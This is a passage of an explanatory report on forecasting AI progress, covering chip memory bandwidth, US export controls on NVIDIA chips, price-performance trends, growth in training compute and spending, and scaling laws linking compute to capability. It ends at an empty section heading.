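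In a 2023 study of 47 AI chips, Epoch AI estimated that speed doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years. Memory capacity, the amount of data a chip's memory can hold, doubled about every four years. Both teams found that speed doubled roughly twice as fast as bandwidth, but the gap widens faster in the MIT figures, where operations per byte grow 32% a year, than in Epoch AI's, where they grow 14%. Epoch AI's speed series mostly leaves out matrix units, so it understates the gap for chips that use those units for AI work.

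Shorter number formats do not widen the gap in the same way, because halving the bits per number also doubles how many numbers the memory can deliver each second.

Chipmakers have responded with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and connect to it through a very wide interface. NVIDIA first used it in a datacentre GPU in 2016, and Del Sozzo and colleagues credit it with sharp increases in both bandwidth and capacity. A forecast that extends the bandwidth trend therefore extrapolates growth that came partly from this one change of technology. HBM is also expensive. For the best chip of each year, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6% annually, at launch prices without adjustment for inflation. Epoch AI calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip, and perhaps the tightest limit on how many chips the industry could make in late 2025.

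### How much of the peak real work reaches

According to Epoch AI, common supercomputer programs run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, compared with 20% to 70% for AI training. Reported figures for large training runs fall in the middle of the AI range. Meta reported 38% to 43% for training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and the cloud provider CoreWeave has reported more than 50% on chips of the same generation.

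Chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed when a model generates text. In 2022, Google engineers published measurements for a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The chips reached 76% of peak when the model read prompts in large batches, 33% when it wrote text for 512 users per batch, and 14% when it wrote text in a set-up tuned for quick answers.

If these shares stay constant, a forecast based on peak speed has the right growth rate for useful speed but the wrong level. If the memory wall pushes them down, peak speed grows faster than useful speed. The reported figures come from different models, chips and years, so they cannot show which has happened.

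### Export rules as a natural experiment

US export rules come close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves others alone. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and NVIDIA has designed chips for China that stay just under each limit.

US export rules score a chip's arithmetic by multiplying its speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in the operation. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 TFLOPS × 8 bits). Under the 2022 rule, a seller needed a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 and its links could carry at least 600 GB per second. NVIDIA cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 GB per second and sold the result as the H800, which kept the H100's full arithmetic speed and memory.

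The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It reported that pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours and covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, an average of 343 TFLOPS per chip. That is 35% of the chip's FP16 peak, not far below what Meta achieved with full-speed links. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the company did much of its arithmetic in an 8-bit format, and the share of the 8-bit peak is only 17%. Its engineers also wrote special low-level code to use the links more efficiently. The slower links evidently made training harder, but they did not stop DeepSeek from training a strong model.

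DeepSeek also reported that in early 2025 its eight-H800 servers each generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. That works out to about 137 TFLOPS per chip, or 14% of the FP16 peak, counting only operations on the model's parameters. This is less than half of what DeepSeek got from the same chip in training.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the test for link speed and relied on the arithmetic score and the score per unit of chip area. NVIDIA responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400, but had better memory than the H100.

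| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 8-bit formats | 1,979 TFLOPS | 296 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Most tokens per second, 70-billion-parameter model, one user | 48 | 57 |
| The same, 30 users with 2,000 tokens each | 1,260 | 1,500 |

The last two rows are ceilings calculated with the roofline model, not test results. They put the H20 19% ahead of the H100, even though it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. In a job limited by peak arithmetic speed, such as pretraining, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100. The H100 is also faster in generation when operators spread a model over many chips and run very large batches, because the H20 then reaches its arithmetic limit first. A limit on operations per second therefore held back training much more than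 running finished models. NVIDIA sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, but this is weak evidence of the chip's quality because Chinese buyers could not legally get a better one from NVIDIA.

The export rules then began to cover memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government partly loosened its controls later that year. Under a rule of January 2026, officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and 4.8 TB per second of bandwidth, meets both conditions. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that the seller must also show that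 the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These figures match the ratios of the chips' arithmetic scores. NVIDIA's B300 scores 56,000, 23.6 times the H20's score and 3.54 times the H200's. The B300's memory bandwidth, about 8 TB per second, is only twice the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's. The policy change was therefore very large in arithmetic performance, the measure that matters most for training, but small in memory bandwidth, the relevant measure for generation with long histories.

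### Measuring chips by workload

If no single specification predicts how much useful work a chip does, one alternative is to estimate how much of a typical job each chip could do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, does this for Epoch AI with an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index expresses each chip's capacity relative to one GB300, a recent NVIDIA chip.

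According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives the GB300 roughly 25 times the H100's capacity for agent work, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The GB300 also has about 1.9 times the capacity of the B300, which uses the same silicon. The difference is that fast links join GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight.

A calculation helps explain how the advantage can exceed the improvement in any single specification. If a model's parameters take up 600 GB, eight H100s, with 640 GB between them, have 5 GB per chip left for users' caches. A group of 72 GB300s has 288 GB per chip, or 20,736 GB in all, which leaves about 280 GB per chip. The GB300 therefore has 3.6 times the memory of the H100 but 56 times the room for caches. For agents with long histories, that room determines how many users a chip can serve.

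To estimate the world's capacity to run agents, Epoch AI combines the index with its data on chip sales, in effect multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's capacity and adding up the results. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this total grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The 8-bit peak speed of the chips grew 2.6-fold, so a forecaster who used it to estimate agent capacity would have missed much of the growth.

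The estimate depends on the chosen workload. Epoch AI's earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumed that every GB200 and GB300 chip in the world served one open model, Kimi K2.6, with three types of request and at least 35 tokens a second for each user. The Vera Rubin result with 1,536 requests, at 31.9 tokens a second per user, falls below that minimum, so an estimate on the same terms would have to assume a smaller batch and a lower total output. For short questions and answers, which need little room for caches, the GB300's lead over the H100 would probably be much smaller than 25-fold.

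Direct tests avoid some of these modelling assumptions. SemiAnalysis replays its recorded agent sessions on real chips. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, also replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt of measured power while answering each one quickly enough. But tests need access to working systems, so they cover fewer chips than modelling can. They also can't produce a long history, because nobody ran coding agents in 2012, and a 2012 chip's score on today's agent work would be a poor measure of how useful it was at the time.

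### Tracking chips by their bottlenecks

The standard measures also become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. Some chips, such as Groq's language processing unit, have no HBM and store a model's parameters in fast memory on the processor itself. Groq's on-chip memory can move 150 TB per second, against about 8 TB per second for the HBM of NVIDIA's B200, but a chart of HBM bandwidth would list the Groq chip as zero. Such chips have so little memory capacity that a large model needs a great many of them. Etched's chips have the operations of one type of AI model built into their circuits, so even their operation counts may not be comparable with a GPU's.

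*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the ratio of operations to memory bandwidth also differs substantially between kinds of agent, model designs and ways of running the same model. Some operators already use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers. They can then choose chips suited to each task, which raises output without any change in the chips' peak speed.

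One proposed remedy is to replace the single trend line with a separate forecast for each type of chip. The forecaster would identify what currently limits each type, whether in its design, manufacture or use, and then estimate how output would change if engineers removed that limit. The limit might be memory bandwidth for a GPU, memory capacity for Groq's chip, and the supply of a specialised manufacturing process for Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. This approach would also capture gains that leave the specifications unchanged, such as those from better software.

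New types of chip have short records, so a forecaster who included them would have to rely on judgement about which problems engineers will solve, when they will solve them, and which designs will win customers. Following only one type of chip may lose little accuracy over a few years, since NVIDIA's GPUs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and much of the rest came from Google's chips, which also rely on HBM. The risk is greater in longer forecasts, because other designs have more time to take over part of the work.

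## Cost per operation, spending and total training compute

AI chips have become more expensive as they have become faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs rose 14.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every five years, and that the price of each year's best chip rose 22.7% a year. A fixed budget therefore buys fewer chips of each new generation, so the total speed it buys grows more slowly than the speed of a single chip.

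### Building a price-performance series

The growth rate of a price-performance series depends on which measure of speed, which price and which chips it uses.

Prices are the hardest part, because datacentre chips rarely have an official one and large customers negotiate bulk deals, often for customised products. Del Sozzo and colleagues looked for launch prices and had to drop about a third of their GPUs from this part of the study because they couldn't find one. Epoch AI instead estimates what buyers were paying when each chip began to ship in volume, using reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It estimates that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Those cuts raise the chip's price-performance by 15%, which a series of launch prices would miss.

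Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly in those years, so Epoch AI counts what they paid their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the profit margin that NVIDIA's customers pay. Measured this way, Google's TPU v6e (a tensor processing unit, Google's own AI chip) offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, while NVIDIA's GB300 offers 2.3 times. Part of that difference comes from the missing margin. If companies move their spending from NVIDIA's chips to Google's, average price-performance will rise even if no chip improves. This shift may be under way, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

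Many developers rent their chips, and rents can move in the opposite direction from purchase prices. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 40% from its low in October 2025, so a dollar buys 29% fewer operations on the same chip. Rents are the better guide to what a training run will cost next year, but purchase prices are safer for a ten-year forecast because temporary shortages affect them less.

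Correcting for inflation raises the growth rate, because a dollar was worth more when the older chips came out. Epoch AI's current estimate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without the correction. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not correct for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year over the period they studied, so their FP16 estimate of 40.8% a year would be about 44% in constant dollars.

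The choice of precision matters more. In the MIT data, speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year in FP16 but only 31.3% in FP32, and counting the doubling from sparsity raises the FP16 figure to 49.7%. Epoch AI avoids the choice by counting bit-operations (speed times bits per operation), as the US export rules do. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gains nothing on this measure, but a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training still gets about twice as many operations per dollar.

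Finally, a series can give every chip model equal weight, follow only the best chip at each date, or weight chips by sales. Epoch AI now uses sales:

performance per dollar = Σ(score × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip in each quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and the GB200, an earlier chip in the same Blackwell generation, for 26%, so these two largely determined the average. A chip that few companies buy has little effect on the average, no matter how good its specifications are.

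### How quickly operations have become cheaper

Estimates made before 2022 of how long price-performance takes to improve tenfold ranged from five to fifteen years. In 2022 Epoch AI assembled data on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI suspected that developers had started buying better GPUs, and recommended about 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time. For the best GPU of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

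The table adds the two recent estimates and extends each rate for ten years.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, best GPU of each month | 26% | 2.95 years | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 33% | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
| Epoch AI 2022, machine-learning GPUs | 40% | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
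| Epoch AI now, average purchase | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

A calculation that costs $100 today would cost about $6 in ten years at the older 2.46-year doubling time and less than $2 at Epoch AI's current rate. A 54-fold gain in computation per dollar would take about 10 years at the current rate and 14 at the older one. The 90% interval for the current rate is 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to a gain of between 22-fold and about 160-fold over ten years.

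In 2022 Epoch AI considered a price-performance doubling time below two years implausible, but its figure for the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025 is 1.7 years. The two series measure different things, so the newer figure doesn't settle whether the older estimate was wrong. The 2022 data used FP32 speeds, which mostly came from general-purpose cores, and gave gaming cards the same weight as datacentre chips. A later estimate by Baily and colleagues, which Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, has similar limits. In that estimate, the price of a teraFLOPS falls 24% a year, equivalent to price-performance rising 32% a year (1/0.76 = 1.32).

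The 49% figure is based on only twelve quarters, which include one large jump. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. In mid-2024, extrapolating the 6% trend would have given a 9% gain over the next six quarters, but the average rose 2.4-fold.

A step like this also makes a fitted curve steeper. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or 40% a year. The regression gives 49% because most of the rise came in the middle. In the extreme case, where a flat record has a single jump halfway through, a line fitted on a logarithmic scale is 1.5 times as steep as the line joining the two ends.

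A longer comparison seems to support the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast in bit-operations. That makes it 37 times more cost-effective, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 had no matrix units, which chipmakers could add only once and which accounted for a factor of 7.4 in the H100. Removing that factor leaves a fivefold gain, or about 20% a year. That rate is too low, since chipmakers have kept improving the units, but it shows how much a growth rate can depend on one invention. A forecaster could defend 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, and should allow for a wide range on both sides.

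### From dollars to training compute

Training compute follows from three quantities:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar × share of peak achieved

Spending here means the cost of the chip time a training run uses. A developer who trains for three months on chips that will last two years counts an eighth of their price, a method called amortisation.

At its peak FP16 speed and a price of $26,000, an H100 does about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per dollar over two years. If training reaches 40% of peak, a dollar buys about 10^18 useful operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of at the time. A run of that size on H100s would use about $520 million of chip time. The full cost would also include the rest of the server, the building, electricity and staff. For a typical one-gigawatt data centre, Epoch AI's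 *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership.

The share of peak performance adds little growth. Among 22 models with usable data, Epoch AI found that it rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval: 1.0 to 1.2). At that pace it would take six years to go from 40% to 70%, and it cannot pass 100%.

Spending has grown much faster. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models, including chips, energy and staff, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), they expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs rising faster, at 3.5-fold a year.

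### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training compute can also be split into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a separate growth curve to each, using the models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out.

| Factor | Growth per year since 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
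| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares compare the logarithms of the growth rates, as in the first section's example. The three rates multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers disclose different facts about different models. Among models for which all three quantities are known, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. The shares are fairly stable, though the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth if the sample includes only the five largest models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster than for this broader group, at about 5-fold a year since 2020.

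Most of this growth came from higher spending. Doubling either the number of chips or the length of a run doubles the cost. Chip time, the product of the two, grew 2.6-fold a year. If chip prices also rose 15% a year, as in the MIT data, spending grew 3.0-fold a year and operations per dollar grew only 1.23-fold. Spending then accounts for 84% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Other figures give a lower share. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year and compute 5-fold, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, and compute 4.2-fold, as it has since 2018, the share is 61%, although the two series cover different models and years. Spending is still the largest contributor at 61%. All these inputs except the chip prices come from Epoch AI or its researchers, so they are not independent checks on one another.

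The growth in run length may end soon. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a certain date. Starting early allows a longer run, while starting late allows the use of better chips and algorithms. If the useful work that a dollar of chip time does grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on the chosen date does an amount of work proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold. That makes g equal to ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the median of Epoch AI's estimates, which range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress shortens the best run, which would last under six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

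Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else made up for it, compute growth would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, at a higher cost per month.

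### When a trend depends on budgets

A trend in price-performance can end because chip designers run out of ways to improve their products. Spending also depends on revenue, investors' confidence and the money available, so its trend can end while chips are still improving.

If the cost of a training run grew 3.5-fold a year from $520 million in 2025, for a run the size of Grok 4's, it would reach about $6 billion in 2027, $78 billion in 2029 and $960 billion in 2031. The 2031 figure is about as much as the whole AI industry's investment in chips and data centres in 2026. The trend has lasted this long partly because it started from tiny budgets.

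Budgets can also change faster than chip designs, which take years to develop. A company can cancel a planned run within weeks, or move its chips from training to serving customers. If spending on the largest runs stopped growing, training compute would still grow 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold a year as price-performance improved. A tenfold increase would then take six or seven years, compared with less than a year and a half at the recent rate. A forecaster who extends a single trend line for training compute assumes that growth in spending and growth in price-performance are equally durable, so forecasting them separately is safer.

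### Growth in the world's supply of AI chips

The number of AI chips sold sets an upper limit on the compute available for training. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy NVIDIA's new H100. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

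Growth in the computing power sold comes from both higher spending and better performance per dollar, and the mix changes from year to year. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's price-performance data add up to spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. Spending therefore drove most of the growth in 2024, while better performance per dollar contributed slightly more than spending in 2025. By these figures, computing power sold grew about 3.1-fold in 2025, somewhat above the 2.5-fold trend, which includes the first half of 2026.

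The total stock of chips has grown faster than new sales. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put growth in the world's installed AI computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both rates can be right, because a surge in sales raises the stock's growth rate for several years. If sales were 1 unit in 2022, rose sixfold in 2023 and then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be 6, 15 and 37.5 units in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The stock, counting only these sales, would be 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units from 2022 to 2025. Its yearly growth would fall from 7-fold to 3.1-fold to 2.7-fold, and would approach 2.5-fold as the effect of the surge faded. Extending the 3.3-fold rate would therefore overstate future growth if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

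Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if they take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

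### Limits of money, power and chip supply

Five companies that run very large data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) pay for much of this growth. Their capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, has been growing about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generate grows about 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended both trends and projected that spending would overtake cash generation around the third quarter of that year. Changing the starting point of the trends shifts the date by about a quarter. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash generation, while Microsoft's was not projected to do so until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

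These companies can keep spending more than they generate, since all five are profitable and can borrow. Lenders have also financed AI developers with short records. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPUs. Broadcom promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of this, most of which pays 5.75% interest, while lenders asked 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that protection. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Financing is less assured in later years, because much of the lenders' security depends on suppliers that profit from the same boom.

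Over a longer period, the size of the economy limits how fast spending can grow. Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion in 2027, and the leading developers want the total compute supply to grow fourfold a year because they can no longer take a larger share of it. With price-performance rising 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

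Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows annual spending of $777 billion in 2026 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. If spending on chips levelled off in the same way, the computing power sold each year would grow only with price-performance, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to 1.7 years. Analysts have been too cautious so far. The Next Web reports that their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. They may forecast flat spending after 2027 more because they are reluctant to extrapolate such fast growth than because they expect something to stop it.

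Power is a slower constraint, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that all AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Long building times also make near-term forecasts easier to check against sites already under construction. In November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the largest site's computing power doubled every seven months, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then, which would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. Another company may be building something larger, but a gigawatt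 site that nobody has started is unlikely to be ready in time. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so slower growth in the largest site need not slow growth in training compute by the same amount.

Chip supply is the limit that most clearly affects prices now. The factories that make the processors' silicon had spare capacity in 2025. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Memory's share of an AI chip's component cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, and SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices have risen sixfold in a year. If chipmakers pass these costs on, price-performance will grow more slowly even while chips keep getting faster. Epoch AI's purchase data end too early to show this. Manufacturers can relieve a shortage by building factories, so high memory prices are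 weak evidence about the 2030s. They matter more for forecasts of the next two or three years, when developers will have to share the output of factories that already exist or are under construction.

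## From training compute to capability

Training compute and AI capability have both grown steadily for years, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. That line is weak evidence that one drives the other, because unrelated quantities that both grow steadily, such as chip speeds and cinema ticket prices, can produce a similar line.

### Correlation between growing series

Suppose a quantity x grows at a constant rate g while a capability score y rises by k points a year. With t for time, and a and c for the starting values:

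x = a·e^(gt), so t = (ln x − ln a) / g

y = c + kt, so y = c + (k/g)(ln x − ln a)

The score is an exact straight-line function of the logarithm of x, so the two correlate perfectly whatever x is.

Core counts pass this test as easily as training compute does. From the P100 to the H100, the number of general-purpose cores on NVIDIA's leading chip grew 29% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. The best ECI score rises about 16.6 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Combining the two trends would suggest that each doubling of cores adds about 45 points of ECI, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. While both trends last, this rule forecasts next year's best score about as well as a rule based on training compute.

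The remedy is to compare models released at about the same time, because growth over time cannot explain differences between them. A regression can do this for many models at once:

capability = a + b·log(compute) + c·(release date)

With logarithms to base 10, b is the capability a model gains over its contemporaries by using ten times the compute, and c is the yearly gain at fixed compute. The data can separate the two only if contemporaries differ in compute. If every developer had followed the same fivefold yearly trend exactly, any split of the total yearly gain between b and c would fit equally well. A developer with more chips may also have better researchers, and b would then include some of the effect of their skill. Experiments that train one model design at several sizes avoid this problem.

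### Scaling laws

Experiments of this kind produced the scaling laws, which relate pretraining loss to compute:

loss = floor + (compute / constant)^(−exponent)

The floor is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted with certainty. The exponent sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

A model with a loss of 1.00 is 0.40 above a floor of 0.60. If the exponent is 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which reduces the gap to 0.28 and the loss to 0.88. Another tenfold increase reduces the loss to 0.80. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.08, although the second adds ten times as many operations. When compute grows by a steady percentage each year, the loss therefore falls by less each year.

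Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models in 2020. Later versions separate the size of the model from the amount of text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used form:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind used this formula to show that most developers were training models that were too large on too little text. Their smaller model, Chinchilla, was trained on more text and reached a lower loss than larger models had with the same compute.

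Scaling laws have produced some accurate forecasts. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. On a different test, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extrapolating that trend would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

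Forecasts of benchmark scores often work in two steps. The forecaster first predicts loss from compute, then converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form, for a test on which scores run from 0% to 100%, the conversion is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − loss)))

L₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the answers right, and b sets how sharply accuracy rises as loss falls past that point. If L₀ is 0.80 and b is 30, a model with a loss of 0.90 scores 5% and one with a loss of 0.76 scores 77%. A forecaster who had seen only models with losses above 0.90 would have little information about either constant.

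In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested forecasts from compute on eleven families of language models, extending each trend to models with ten times the compute. Forecasts of the average score on a group of hard reasoning tasks missed by 6 percentage points on average, and forecasts for individual tasks missed by 18. Averages are easier to forecast because the errors on single tasks partly cancel. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues add that scores on a single benchmark can level off while loss keeps improving, and that larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tests. These early tests predate reasoning models, so they are better evidence about base models than about the systems people now use.

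### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that developers need to reach a given loss or score. Chinchilla is an example, since it achieved more with the same number of operations. The regression above measures it directly. At a fixed capability, the compute a developer needs falls each year by this factor:

efficiency gain = 10^(c/b)

If ten times the compute adds 0.4 units of capability, and a year of better methods adds 0.2 units at fixed compute, then a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress between twofold and sixfold a year.

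*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates capability from benchmark scores instead of loss. It fits the equation behind ECI, which Epoch AI developed from this work, to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It excludes models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models give little basis for comparing one benchmark with another. On the paper's scale, which differs from ECI's, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

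The capability scores predicted a measure that was not used to fit them. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models for which METR had published time horizons, fitted a line from the capability score to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the other 40%. The scores explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), while the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A single score still misses some differences between models. Claude models did better than their scores implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, and Google's models showed the opposite pattern.

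The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The paper's estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Part of the 0.55 units would have come from better algorithms even without any growth in compute. As a rough calculation, if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve twofold, effective compute grows tenfold. Algorithms then supply 30% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or 0.17 units a year. If algorithms improve sixfold, they supply 53%, or 0.29 units.

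GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out a month apart in 2025, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher, 2.65 against 2.51, with about a fifth of the training compute. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the score rises by 0.55, so GPT-5's lead of 0.14 is worth another factor of two in effective compute. By this rough measure, OpenAI got about ten times as much effective compute from each operation as xAI, equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress. Estimates of both models' training compute are uncertain, but a twofold or threefold error would still leave a large gap.

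The link between one run's compute and capability weakened further in 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the best available when they came out, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less. A forecaster who extended the fivefold yearly trend from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would have expected the leading model of mid-2026 to use 2.5 × 10^27, more than 25 times as much as most Claude models did.

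Anthropic has an interest in this point because it wants regulators to lower the threshold that defines a frontier model in California and New York law from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also use it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total computing power may therefore remain a useful predictor of capability after the size of its largest training run no longer is.

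### The loss records of late 2026

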